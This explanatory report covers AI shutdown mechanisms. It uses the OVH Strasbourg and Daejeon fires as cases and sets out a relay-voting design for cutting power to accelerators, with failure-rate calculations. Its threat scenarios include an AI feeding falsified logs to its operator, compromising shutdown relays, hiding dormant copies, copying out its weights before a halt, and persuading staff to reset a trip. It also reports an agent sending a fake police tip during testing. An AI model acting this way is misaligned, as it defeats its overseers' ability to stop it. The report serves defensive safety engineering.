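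A rival without access to the switch might still persuade the United States to shut down its own data centers by making an ordinary cyberattack look like the work of a rogue American model. In the RAND exercise, participants favored incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. An AI agent could also raise a false alarm. During internal testing, one of Anthropic's agents sent a fake homicide tip to the Philadelphia police, according to FOX 13 Seattle.

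Governments are the other worry. The June order to Anthropic is the best evidence, although nobody cut power. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). But the government didn't publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The article suggests that the most likely authority is a 2018 export-control law, which the department often uses to send private letters to chip exporters, but it describes the breadth of this order as unprecedented. Some people speculated that the government had singled Anthropic out, because the Department of War had designated it a supply-chain risk in February.

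Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believes the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company says that in the demonstration it reviewed, this method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argues that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders can't compare its account with the government's evidence. The company accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent and fair process set by law.

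Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, uses the same episode to defend his bill. He argues that the government had to improvise with a trade law that has no defined risk thresholds and no options between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would let officials restrict a system before shutting it down. This is a fair reply to people who fear a new power, because the government has already stopped two models without the bill. A statute would still need courts and officials willing to enforce its limits. The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

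Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, doesn't want any government in charge of the switch and would leave it with the companies that own the models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has endorsed emergency switches under human control. Leaving the switch with the company would prevent political misuse, but it would not protect against a company that refused to stop.

One compromise is to divide control of the off switch. Suppose a company, a regulator and a judge each hold a key, and each has a 2 percent chance in a given year of misusing it or losing it to an attacker. If any one key could halt the site, the chance of a wrongful halt would be about 6 percent a year. If a halt needed two keys, the chance would be about 0.1 percent, provided the three holders failed independently.

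Requiring a second key also makes the switch less reliable in a real emergency. If each of three holders independently has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable or refusing to act, a switch that needs one key fails in one emergency out of 1,000, and a switch that needs two fails in about one out of 36. Reactor designers face the same trade-off with pressure sensors, but they don't have to guard against a political opponent gaining control of one, as the designers of a shutdown switch do with keys.

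## How long it takes to make a redundantly powered building dark

Once the right people have agreed to cut the power, somebody still has to disconnect every source that could keep the computers running. This took one and a half to two and a half hours during a fire on March 10, 2021, at a Strasbourg data center owned by the French cloud company OVH (now OVHcloud). BEA-RI, France's industrial accident investigator, reconstructed the night in *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022).

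### The Strasbourg fire

Two redundant 20-kilovolt lines fed the site, with diesel generators and rooms of lead-acid batteries as backup. The fire broke out almost simultaneously in a UPS and its batteries, which were in separate rooms on the ground floor of SBG2, a six-level building. The investigators couldn't establish the cause. A guard reached one of the power rooms two minutes after the alarm and found thick black smoke. Firefighters arrived at 00:59, saw electric arcs, and had to hold back most of their water while the equipment was live.

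| Time | Event | Minutes after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 00:35 | Fire alarm sounds | |
| 00:58 | Order to cut the site's power | 0 |
| 01:13 | OVH staff cut the backup supplies of SBG2 | 15 |
| 01:28 | OVH staff cut the backup supplies of the other three buildings | 30 |
| 01:50 | Grid operator cuts the supply at a substation upstream of the site | 52 |
| 02:14 | Current still present in SBG2, now entirely ablaze | 76 |
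| About 02:30 | Site electrically safe, in the investigators' estimate | 92 |
| 03:28 | No current left on the site | 150 |

The fire destroyed SBG2 and four of the 12 rooms in a neighboring building, but injured nobody. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were offline.

Some press reports, including one by DCD, give 01:30 as the time grid power was cut. That seems to be a mistake, because BEA-RI gives 01:50 in its accounts of both the firefighting and the grid operator's work.

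The two end times are harder to reconcile. The earlier one, 02:30, is an estimate. BEA-RI thinks the batteries lasted about 20 minutes after the other supplies stopped, which roughly fits the current that firefighters found at 02:14. Crews began using water on a large scale at about 02:30. The later time comes from the fire service's chronology of its operation and may be when somebody confirmed that nothing on the site was live.

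The fire service's own report suggests a longer delay. Donelan (2022), in *OVH data center fire (2021) report*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, relays press coverage saying that the site lost its outside supply only at 03:28. Even then, there was still current in the inverters, which turn a UPS's battery power into alternating current. The grid operator is the better authority on when it opened its own switch, so the grid supply was probably cut at 01:50. But some of the UPS equipment may well have stayed live after 02:30.

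### What caused the delay

The site had no main cutoff that was easy to reach in a fire, so the grid supply had to be cut by Strasbourg Électricité Réseaux, the local network operator, which the fire service alerted at 00:52. Before its team arrived, the operator was asked whether it could switch off the smaller substation that fed SBG2, but it declined because the substation belonged to OVH.

The team reached the site at 01:27, but by then the fire was too close to the on-site substations for anyone to work there safely. The operator therefore cut the supply remotely at a point farther upstream, 58 minutes after the first call. Travel and ruling out the nearer switches seem to have taken up most of that time.

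Generators were another obstacle because they start automatically when the grid fails, even during a fire. OVH's staff therefore had to disable them before grid power was cut. BEA-RI lists this among the causes of delay, but the staff finished 22 minutes before the grid power went off, so disabling the generators faster would not have made the site dark any sooner.

The last source of power was SBG2's 800 batteries. The grid operator gave a figure of 20 minutes, but nobody at the scene had precise information about how long the batteries would last. Firefighters knew that the current would stop eventually, but not when they could safely approach with water.

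A simple formula shows which delays mattered. Let *g* be the time needed to cut the grid supply, *n* the time needed to disable the generators, and *b* the time the batteries last. Two teams can do the first two jobs at once, but the batteries begin to run down only when both are finished. The time from the order until the building is dark is then

*T* = max(*g*, *n*) + *b*

For the whole Strasbourg site, *g* was 52 minutes, *n* was 30 and *b* was about 20, which gives 72 minutes, or 02:10. The firefighters still found current slightly later than that, and the investigators' time of 02:30 implies that *b* was closer to 40. The fire had probably destroyed many of the servers the batteries were powering, and batteries last longer at partial load.

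OVH's staff disabled SBG2's generators at 01:13, 15 minutes after the order. If they could have switched off the grid supply themselves at that point, the building would have gone dark at 01:33, after 20 minutes on battery and about an hour earlier than it did. With a switch that also disconnected the batteries, it would have gone dark at 01:13.

That might not have saved the building. BEA-RI also blames the building's design, the lack of automatic extinguishers and a shortage of water. The floors were wooden, and openings that let in outside air to cool the servers also let smoke spread to every level within 15 minutes. Sprinklers could have started before anyone cut the power, without putting a firefighter at risk of electrocution.

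### Three steps to isolate a site

BEA-RI concludes that making a data center electrically safe for rescuers takes three steps:

1. Shut off the main supply.
2. Neutralize the generators so that they can't start.
3. Discharge the batteries.

It also found that redundant supplies and generators, though essential to normal service, can hinder rescuers if the operator hasn't prepared an emergency procedure and a simple way to disable them. An operator may lose more time if it hasn't decided in advance which customers' computing it can tolerate switching off.

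Discharging a battery is slow, but disconnecting it, as US code requires for a UPS inside a computer room, can be almost instantaneous. A disconnected battery no longer powers the servers, though it stays charged and can still hurt someone who touches it. At Strasbourg the batteries and the UPS were on fire, so a manual disconnect would have needed a control outside those rooms to be of any use.

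In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) described new procedures for cutting power quickly and clearer electrical documents for fire crews. It was also installing remote cutoffs for separate zones, so that an emergency in one zone would not stop customers' servers in the others. Local fire services had visited all of its sites within four months of the fire. OVH did not say how long a complete cut should now take, so it is hard to tell how much faster it can cut power than before.

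### The Daejeon fire

Staff at the South Korean government data center that burned in Daejeon on September 26, 2025, had an emergency procedure but didn't follow it. Workers were moving lithium-ion UPS batteries out of a fifth-floor computer room to reduce the fire risk. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that the state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, presumes that sparks between two battery racks started the fire, after workers had failed to cut all the power to the racks or insulate the cable ends properly. 김's *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'* reports that they had switched off only one of eight battery-rack breakers.

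The day after the fire, a vice minister gave a different account, saying that the battery where it started was already disconnected from power, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Proactive Shutdown to Safeguard Information Systems*. He may have been repeating what the center told him. A verbal report that a circuit is dead is weak evidence in a building with so many power sources, so a crew needs to measure the voltage.

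Under the center's emergency manual, staff should have cut power to the computer room before firefighters arrived. The auditors found that they hadn't, and had instead asked the firefighters not to use water. The center had written instructions for battery fires in October 2024, but 김 reports that the manual stayed on one official's computer and never reached staff. Fire drills lasted about ten minutes on average and didn't cover battery fires. Firefighters also had trouble getting the building's plans, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Acting Fire Agency Chief* (2025).

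Most of the center's computers stopped because the ministry turned them off. The fire had disrupted the air conditioning, and the vice minister said officials shut down 647 government systems before the servers could overheat. A later government plan, 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), puts the total at 709, every system in the center. Because the shutdown was deliberate, Daejeon doesn't provide a second measurement of how long a power cut takes. It does show that an operator can stop hundreds of systems to protect them, and that the same operator may neglect the power cutoff that firefighters need.

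Full recovery took 95 days, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The government has since announced a goal of restoring its most important systems within an hour of a disaster (최, *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄*, 2026). This is sensible for public services, but an AI company that prepared its model in the same way could have it running elsewhere an hour after a halt.

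### From a burning building to an AI halt

Halting an AI system should be easier in one respect than making a building safe for firefighters, because only the accelerators have to lose power. A disconnected battery can't run a model, but it can stay dangerous to a fire crew for hours. According to DRIEAT Île-de-France's *Rapport de l'Inspection des installations classées* (2025), lithium batteries in a data center in Clichy, near Paris, caught fire in April 2023 and stayed for ten hours in thermal runaway, a reaction that produces its own heat. The cells in Daejeon were reportedly of a type that can keep burning without oxygen from the air, as Uptime Institute explains.

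Staff halting an AI system would also usually be able to reach the switchgear, because there would be no fire, and they might have a cutoff ready, which OVH's staff did not. The 92 to 150 minutes at Strasbourg therefore show how long power cutoff can take at an unprepared site. A site with breakers built for the purpose would probably be much faster, since a breaker opens in well under a second once it receives the signal.

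Without that preparation, a large AI site could take longer to make dark than the Strasbourg site did. OVH had declared 12.5 megawatts of generators there in 2016 and had added more by the time of the fire, whereas the largest AI sites need hundreds of megawatts. Suppose such a site has 100 generators, and two technicians, working separately, need three minutes to disable each one. In the formula, *n* would be 150 minutes, and disabling the generators would probably take longer than disconnecting the grid. If the generators fed a few switchboards with breakers that staff could lock open, the same two people might finish in ten minutes.

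Some AI halls are much simpler. The accelerators at Microsoft's Atlanta site have no backup generators or UPS, so *n* and *b* are close to zero and cutting the utility supply is enough. But the utility still has to cut it, which at Strasbourg took nearly an hour from the first call, even though the operator could open the switch remotely and a fire was visible. A government that planned to halt such a site through its utility would need to agree in advance on who may give the order and which switch to open.

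The formula measures time from the order to shut down, so it excludes the time taken to decide, which might be longer than the switching in an AI emergency. The guard at Strasbourg could see smoke, but OpenAI's staff had only an alert in September 2026, and they took hours to stop a training run even though they had no fire or substations to deal with. Concern for the equipment may also make people hesitate, as it did when staff in Daejeon were deciding whether to use water.

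Nobody at Strasbourg was trying to keep the power on, either. An intruder with access to the building's control software might restart generators or close breakers again, so staff would have to lock the equipment open by hand or cut its control connections.

An operator could time a drill to find out how long its own site takes to go dark. BEA-RI recommended electrical isolation exercises for Strasbourg. The drill would be the reverse of the "pull the plug" test in Tier certification, starting with an order to halt and ending when the last accelerator lost power. The operator could run it before the hall took on any customers.

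## How a facility could be wired to halt when a signal is lost

The Strasbourg facility took so long to lose power because people had to cut each source separately and couldn't reach some of the switches. A de-energize-to-trip facility would have breakers next to the accelerators, held closed by a continuous signal. If the signal stopped for any reason, the breakers would open and cut the power.

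Nobody seems to have published a wiring design for a facility that halts when a signal is lost. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, criticize current US proposals for dealing with who should decide to stop an AI system while neglecting how to carry out the decision. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the simplest workable off switch among its open research questions. Technology is probably not the obstacle, since Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, see no technological hurdles to data center controls, but say mechanisms built into the chips lack even functional prototypes.

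The design described here is an untested illustration that combines parts electricians and safety engineers already use. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) compares such switches to the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants when conditions become hazardous. Engineers have standard methods for estimating how often those systems fail, and the same methods work for a data center.

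### Where to put the breakers

The breakers have to be downstream of the UPS, because it would respond to a deliberate cut upstream as it does to any other grid failure, by supplying backup power. Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

Most racks have two feeds, so path A and path B each need breakers between the UPS output and the accelerators. According to *Transforming Future Data Center Operations and Management via Physical AI* (2025), UPS power usually goes through distribution units to both the racks and the cooling equipment. Only the accelerators should lose power in a halt, so a designer would have to split this distribution into two sets of panels, one for the accelerators and the other for cooling, fire detection, lighting and storage. The stored weights and operating records would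 then survive the halt, and investigators could read them. Firefighters would still need an emergency power off (EPO) control that cuts both sets.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers whether to unplug a whole data center, including its backup power, or only certain AI chips. It advises against housing important non-AI computing in the same data center as AI chips.

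### The hold-in circuit

*OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a small working circuit of this kind in a self-driving research vehicle. An operator has to hold down a button. If the button's signal drops even briefly, a controller stops energizing a relay, a spring pulls the relay open, and the motor loses power. The circuit works independently of the vehicle's main computer but still relies on the controller's firmware, which is software that an intruder might alter. A data center should avoid relying on firmware where it can.

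A larger version could work like this:

1. Three separate signal generators each send a pulsed "all clear" along their own cable to their own relay. The cables take different routes through the building.
2. Each relay stays closed as long as its pulses arrive. Pulses are safer than a steady voltage, because a short circuit to another live wire could imitate a steady voltage and hold the relay closed.
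3. The relay contacts form a voting circuit that passes current as long as at least two of the three relays are closed.
4. This current energizes the undervoltage releases in the accelerator breakers. It also energizes a contactor (a heavy-duty relay) between each rack's battery and its electronics.
5. If two relays open, the current stops, and springs open all the breakers and contactors.
6. The breakers stay open until people on site close them by hand.

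The voting circuit has three parallel branches, one with contacts from relays 1 and 2, one with contacts from relays 2 and 3, and one with contacts from relays 1 and 3. If relay 1 opens because of a loose wire, current still flows through the branch containing relays 2 and 3. If two relays open, every branch has a gap. If relay 1's contacts have welded shut, the other two relays can still break all three branches.

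Emergency buttons would cut the coil current downstream of the voting circuit, so a person in the building could halt the hall even if all three generators were still sending pulses. Like a reactor's trip circuit, this circuit would need its own battery-backed supply so that dips in the grid wouldn't halt the hall.

Rack batteries add a lot of hardware to the cutoff. A hall with 500 racks needs 500 contactors, and each has to interrupt direct current, which is harder to interrupt than alternating current because direct current never passes through zero. Microsoft's Atlanta design is easier to convert because its accelerators have no UPS to disconnect. An operator who has the choice can eliminate the contactors, the most numerous parts of the cutoff, by leaving batteries out of the racks.

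Restoring the signal should not restart anything. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a hostile AI may leave dormant copies that resume when people relax their precautions, so he wants people to eliminate the threat before relaxing them. Requiring a manual reset gives staff time to check that the threat is gone. This requires leaving out the motors that let operators close some breakers remotely and setting the servers to stay off when power returns.

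### What could drop the signal

The simplest cause of a halt is an order, as when someone in the building presses a button or a regulator elsewhere stops sending a signal that the generators require. Colgan and colleagues find that no federal or state official could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a runaway AI system in the United States today. If a company refused to act, they think the realistic route would be through the courts. Better wiring wouldn't change that, but it would let an operator carry out a valid order in seconds.

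The paper describes six increasingly drastic responses to a runaway AI system, with facility shutdown by the operator fourth and disconnection from the grid last. According to the paper, a facility shutdown might fail because the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A hold-in signal from outside, which the facility must receive to keep running, would help when the operator can't be reached. But anyone who could cut the line carrying the signal could also shut down the site, so the operator would want several lines on different routes, or a delay between losing the signal and shutting down.

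The signal could also stop when a permission lapses. Each generator could contain a timer that somebody has to renew every 24 hours, much like the licenses proposed for AI chips. The timer would work with chips already in use, and it would cut their power instead of relying on them to stop computing.

The most natural use of a hold-in signal is to halt the facility when monitoring is lost, because an operator would rarely want to run a dangerous model unobserved. *Doberman* (2026) describes control software for laboratory experiments with a comparable safeguard. The main program regularly updates a file on a computer in another building or institution, and a small program there raises an alarm if the updates stop. In an AI facility, the remote program could stop one generator's pulses instead of raising an alarm. Each generator should have its own remote program, since a crash in a shared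 one would halt the entire hall.

AI companies already accept part of this principle. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, partly to extend the coverage of its monitoring. Management made that decision, and nothing in the account suggests an automatic trip. OpenAI also has a monitor that reviews a model's whole sequence of actions and can pause the session if the model seems to be bypassing a limit, and the same detection could be used to stop the pulses.

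But a regular message from a monitor proves only that the monitor is running, so a hold-in circuit protects much better against a monitor that stops working than against one that receives false data. In one scenario from Colgan and colleagues, an AI agent gives its operator falsified logs for several weeks while breaking into a few hundred organizations. The monitor would report normal operation, and the breakers would stay closed. According to Axios, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which the company has patched.

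Gruetzemacher would reserve automatic cutoffs for accidental loss of control, such as groups of agents interacting too fast for people to intervene. He expects those events to end once the agents lose their connection to each other. A hostile AI adapts, so he prefers deliberate, escalating measures against it. His approach seems right for shutdowns that affect a whole country. But an automatic halt at a single facility is much less disruptive, and it is most useful against a hostile model early, before anyone has verified what is happening and the model has copied itself.

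### Cutting at once or saving first

If power is cut immediately, a training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint. On average this is half the interval between checkpoints, or about 15 minutes of computing for a run that saves every 30 minutes. Delaying the cut can avoid this loss. When the signal drops, the management software receives a warning and saves a checkpoint, and the breakers open a few minutes later.

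*The Operation Control System for the Tianlai Experiment* (2026) describes an ordinary timed shutdown at a radio telescope. A program checks the voltage entering the UPS every 10 seconds. If an outage lasts more than 15 minutes, the program switches off devices over the local network and logs into the servers to shut them down, because the batteries might overheat. This suits a telescope, where no one is resisting the shutdown, but it would be a poor last resort against an intruder because it depends on the network, the servers and the program all working as intended.

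An AI facility could let the software save its work while a separate hardware timer enforces the deadline. The timer would open the breakers after, say, ten minutes, whether or not the software had finished saving. The software should have no way to extend the deadline.

Ten minutes might be long enough to copy a model out of the facility. A connection carrying 100 billion bits a second could transfer 5 terabytes of weights (40 trillion bits) in just under seven minutes. The first step should therefore be to disconnect the hall from outside networks. The same relays could do this by cutting power to the equipment at the ends of the fiber. The run can still save to storage inside the building.

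An intruder who controls the training software could save a corrupted checkpoint or overwrite a good one. Keeping a few older checkpoints on storage that the training software can't alter would limit the loss.

A sensible design might use both kinds of stop. A missed renewal or a silent monitor is usually an administrative or technical fault, so it could start the timed stop, while an emergency button would cut the power immediately. For inference, the delay could also give customers time to switch to another system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that critical tasks, such as driving, may need to pass to a specialized system after a shutdown. A gradual reduction is also easier on the grid, because a sudden disconnection can raise its frequency and voltage, according to *From Grid to Chip* (2026).

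### Heat after the halt

Accelerators are much easier to stop than reactors because they have no decay heat. An accelerator makes heat only from the electricity it uses, so it stops making heat once the capacitors have emptied.

Some heat remains in the metal and the coolant. Suppose a 120-kilowatt rack contains 100 kilograms of copper that is 40 degrees Celsius hotter than the room. Copper holds about 385 joules per kilogram per degree, so the stored heat is

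100 × 385 × 40 = 1.54 million joules

The running rack would produce that much heat in about 13 seconds. The coolant can carry it away if the pumps keep running for a few minutes after the halt.

A shutdown is dangerous if the cooling stops while the chips are still running. Data Center Dynamics' *ASHRAE publishes liquid cooling guidelines as chip power moves into uncharted territory* quotes a warning from ASHRAE, a professional society for heating and cooling engineers, that a loss of cooling "can be catastrophic" for the most powerful chips. The chips may slow down, or a rapid rise in temperature may damage them. The engineering consultancy Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* says that water temperatures in dense data centers can rise within seconds of an interruption.

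The pumps therefore belong on the separate supply, with their own UPS, and should run longer than any rack battery could last. If one of 500 contactors stuck, its rack would keep computing on battery power for several minutes and could overheat with the pumps off.

The margin a particular rack needs is less certain. ASHRAE has asked researchers to measure how liquid-cooled equipment behaves when coolant flow partly or completely stops, with chips producing up to 1,000 watts each. Until designers have such data for their own equipment, they should test the halt on one rack before relying on it in a whole hall. The test should include the cooling controls, since chillers sized for 100 megawatts may not handle a sudden drop to almost no load well.

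### How voting changes the odds

A single relay would be simpler than three, but formulas from the process industries can be used to calculate what the extra two add. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derives the chance of a failure on demand. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) derives the rate of false trips. In the table, "one of two" means that either of two relays can halt the hall, and "two of three" means that two of the three must trip to halt it.

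| Relays needed for a halt | Chance of failure on demand | False trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | *λτ*/2 | *s* |
| One of two | (*λτ*)²/3 | 2*s* |
| Two of three | (*λτ*)² | 6*s*²*r* |

Here *λ* is how many times per year a relay develops a hidden fault that would prevent it from opening, *τ* is the time between tests in years, *s* is how many times per year a relay opens when it shouldn't, and *r* is the repair time in years.

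The chance that a single relay fails during the one-year interval is about *λτ*. A fault that appears at a random time stays hidden for half the interval on average, so the average chance that the relay is in a failed state is *λτ*/2. The chance that both relays in a pair fail is (*λτ*)². The second failure comes, on average, two-thirds of the way through the interval, leaving the pair out of action for the remaining third, which gives (*λτ*)²/3. Two-of-three voting fails if any of its three pairs of relays fails, so its figure is three times that of a single pair.

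The one-of-two arrangement has the most false trips, because either relay can stop the hall by mistake. With two of three, any of the three relays can open first, at a combined rate of 3*s*. The hall stops only if one of the other two also opens before staff repair the first, and the chance of that is 2*sr*. The rate of false trips is therefore 6*s*²*r*.

Suppose each relay develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a year and opens falsely at a rate of 0.1 a year. Staff test all the relays once a year and fix any false opening within 24 hours. These values are examples; a designer would use data for the actual parts. The middle columns treat every failure as independent. The others assume that 10 percent of failures have a common cause that affects all the relays at once.

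| Relays needed for a halt | Failure on demand, independent | Failure on demand, 10% common | False trips a year, independent | False trips a year, 10% common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One of two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two of three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.00016 | 0.01 |

If the relays fail independently, two-of-three voting fails to halt the hall in one emergency out of 2,500 and causes a false trip about once in 6,000 years. A single relay fails to halt it in one emergency out of 100 and causes a false trip every ten years.

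#### Common causes

Nobody should believe the figure of 6,000 years, because relays can fail together just as redundant power paths can, for example if they come from the same bad batch. Lundteigen and Rausand handle this by setting aside a share of the failures, called *β*, and treating them as one extra component that voting can't help with. For two-of-three voting, the chance of a failure on demand becomes

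((1 − *β*)*λτ*)² + *βλτ*/2

With *β* at 10 percent, the first term is about 0.0003 and the second is 0.001, so common causes account for about three-quarters of the total. In Lundteigen and Rausand's own example, which uses more reliable parts, they account for about 87 percent.

False trips increase by a larger factor. A single relay causes 0.1 false trips a year, and the common share of that is 0.01 a year, or one per century. That is a tenth of the single-relay rate but about 60 times the independent figure. The real number could be higher, since Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, also count false alarms from outside the circuit, such as a detector that mistakes reflected sunlight for fire. A monitor that mistakes ordinary model behavior for an attack would also cause a false trip, and no arrangement of relays could prevent it.

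On these numbers, two-of-three voting is the better of the two redundant designs once common-cause failures are counted. If they are left out, one-of-two is a third as likely to fail to halt the hall. Including them makes the two designs almost equally likely to fail (0.0011 for one-of-two and 0.0013 for two-of-three), but one-of-two still causes 20 times as many false trips. Buying relays from different manufacturers and keeping their cables apart would improve two-of-three voting further.

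Voting covers only one part of the cutoff. Lundteigen and Rausand add up the failure chances of the sensors, the logic and the equipment that carries out the action, because a failure in any of them makes the whole function fail. In this design, the breakers may add more to the total chance of failure than the relays do.

### Stuck breakers

A breaker that has stayed closed for years may not open when its coil loses current. If breakers develop hidden faults as often as the relays do, and staff also test them once a year, each has a 1 percent chance of failing to open when needed. A group of racks with two power paths and a breaker on each loses power only if both breakers open, so the chance that the racks stay powered is about 2 percent, or 15 times the voting relays' chance of failure.

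Putting two breakers in series on each path would make shutdown more reliable, because either breaker could cut the power. If 10 percent of breaker failures have a cause shared by both breakers in a pair, the chance that a given path stays live is 0.0011, and the chance that at least one of the two paths does is 0.0022. Adding 0.0013 for relay failures gives 0.0035, so shutdown would fail in roughly one emergency in 280. The extra breakers would reduce uptime only slightly, since one that opened by mistake would cut only one path and the other would still power the racks.

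The chance that at least one group of racks stays on grows with the size of the hall. In a hall with ten such groups, the chance is a little over 2 percent. One group would hold a tenth of the accelerators, too few for the original training run but more than enough to run a model.

*Concepts Rookie Book* (2025), a training text for operators of Fermilab's particle accelerators in Illinois, describes a backup for failed shutoffs. If any safety input is bad, a controller switches off a device that lets the beam through, then checks that the device turned off correctly and quickly. If it didn't, the controller signals the one upstream, which switches off its own device. Fermilab also provides two ways to stop the beam from reaching each area.

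An AI hall could do the same with electric current sensors. If electricity were still flowing to the accelerators half a second after the trip, the circuit would open the breaker at the UPS output. The cooling and storage would need a separate UPS to keep running. The sensors would also help answer Feldgoise and colleagues' question of how to verify that a shutdown had worked. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests checking the building's power draw and backup generation from outside, and perhaps using thermal imaging.

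### Bypassed trips

Operators may disable the circuit if it trips falsely too often, as Trinity did with its emergency buttons. Ye says that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust in a safety system, which can lead them to bypass it temporarily or permanently. Each restart also risks human error. The process-safety standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips, and designers of AI facilities should do the same.

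If a technician bypasses one of the three relays for maintenance by forcing it to stay closed, both of the others have to open to halt the hall. The chance of a failure on demand then rises to *λτ*, or 0.02 in the example, which is twice the chance with a single relay.

The safer rule is to put a relay in its open position for testing, as with a reactor's sensor channels, and to limit how long the work may take. A single shared key for all the bypass switches would prevent anyone from disabling two relays at once. A fourth relay would allow true bypasses, as in a reactor, but would require more equipment.

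### Untested paths

All these figures assume that the yearly test finds every fault. A test that opens the relays but not the breakers would miss a stuck breaker, for instance. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), a reliability guide, includes a separate term for the faults that incomplete tests leave behind. Suppose the yearly test of a single relay catches 90 percent of its faults, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The chance of a failure on demand is then

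0.9 × 0.02 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.019

Missing a tenth of the faults nearly doubles the figure. Repair time matters far less. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas that include repair time, but a 24-hour repair raises the single relay's 0.01 by only about half a percent.

Uptime engineering makes the tests easier. At a concurrently maintainable site, staff can open the breakers on path A while path B powers the accelerators, then do the reverse. This lets them test the real breakers several times a year without interrupting a training run.

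They could also test one relay every four months instead of all three on the same day. Staggering the tests cuts the independent part of the failure figure by a third. The larger benefit is that a common fault would show up within four months, provided staff who find one bad relay check the others at once. On the earlier assumptions, the chance of a failure on demand falls from 0.0013 to about 0.00055. A technician is also less likely to repeat a mistake on all three relays if the work is months apart.

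Testing each path separately does not prove that the whole hall shuts down. Racks move, contractors add temporary feeds, and someone may plug an accelerator rack into the supply meant for storage. Even if that supply can carry only 5 percent of a 100-megawatt hall's load, it could run about 40 racks of 120 kilowatts each. Special plugs would prevent accidental misconnections, and an annual test that halts everything would reveal most others. A training site could schedule the test between runs. Staff would also have to check the rack batteries, because if each of 500 well-maintained contactors had a 1 percent chance of failing, about five would stick.

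### Controls that an intruder can reach

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in 2025 that most AI safety measures assume people can shut down the hardware by cutting its power. He warned that this assumption may not hold for "devious" models, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models* (2025). Colgan and colleagues raise the more specific worry that an AI agent might compromise the computers that would relay a shutdown order.

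In the illustrative design, software can influence the generators, but the relays, coils and springs that follow operate without it. An intruder who took over two of the three watchers could keep the pulses going and prevent an automatic halt, but the emergency buttons would still work because they interrupt the coil current directly. Once the breakers were open, an intruder could not restore power to the accelerators by starting the generators or taking over the UPS controls, because the breakers would separate both from the accelerators.

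This only holds if nobody later adds convenient features, such as remote control of the breakers. Many modern breakers can connect to a building's network so that staff can read and operate them remotely. A connection that can close the breakers defeats the purpose of the design, because someone could use it to restore power from a distance. One that can only open them still exposes the operator to expensive sabotage, but it leaves the hall in its safe state. Operators who want remote readings could send them through a one-way link, which has no path for incoming commands.

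*Designing the Hardware Off-Switch for AI Accelerators*, a blog post by Promwad, an electronics design firm that sells this kind of work, applies similar ideas inside the chip. It calls for an off-switch with few dependencies and a predictable shutdown time. A chip-level switch could halt one accelerator instead of a whole row, but a flaw in the chip's design would affect every copy.

People can also defeat the circuit. A model or an intruder might persuade a technician that a real halt was a false trip and should be reset quickly. Requiring two people with separate keys for a reset, and a call to someone outside the building, would make that harder. The Singapore Consensus says that verifying emergency mechanisms against both human error and exploitation by AI systems is a significant challenge. Engineers have decades-old methods for the wiring, but nobody yet has a failure rate for the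 monitors or the people to put into the formulas.

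## What a halting facility would cost its operator and the grid

Microsoft already runs accelerators near Atlanta that stop when the grid fails. They have no on-site generators, UPS or second set of power cords. Microsoft says that leaving these out saves its customers money and lets it open sites sooner. The company claims "4×9 availability at 3×9 cost", meaning 99.99 percent availability for the usual cost of 99.9 percent. It made this claim in November 2025, about a month after the first two buildings began operating, so the figure is a forecast about the local grid, not a record of the site's performance.

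### Whether backup power pays for itself

*Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the site's capital cost is $24.1 billion and that its computing equipment can draw 636 megawatts. Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, bases these estimates on satellite and drone images, company disclosures and a model of the cooling equipment, and either figure could be off by a fair amount.

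If the equipment lasts five years and is idle for 0.01 percent of that time, the operator wastes 0.01 percent of what it paid, or $2.4 million. Perfect backup power could save no more than that, so it would have to cost less than about $3,800 per megawatt to pay for itself. If the grid were down 0.1 percent of the time, the break-even price would be about $38,000 per megawatt. Generators and a UPS almost certainly cost much more than either figure.

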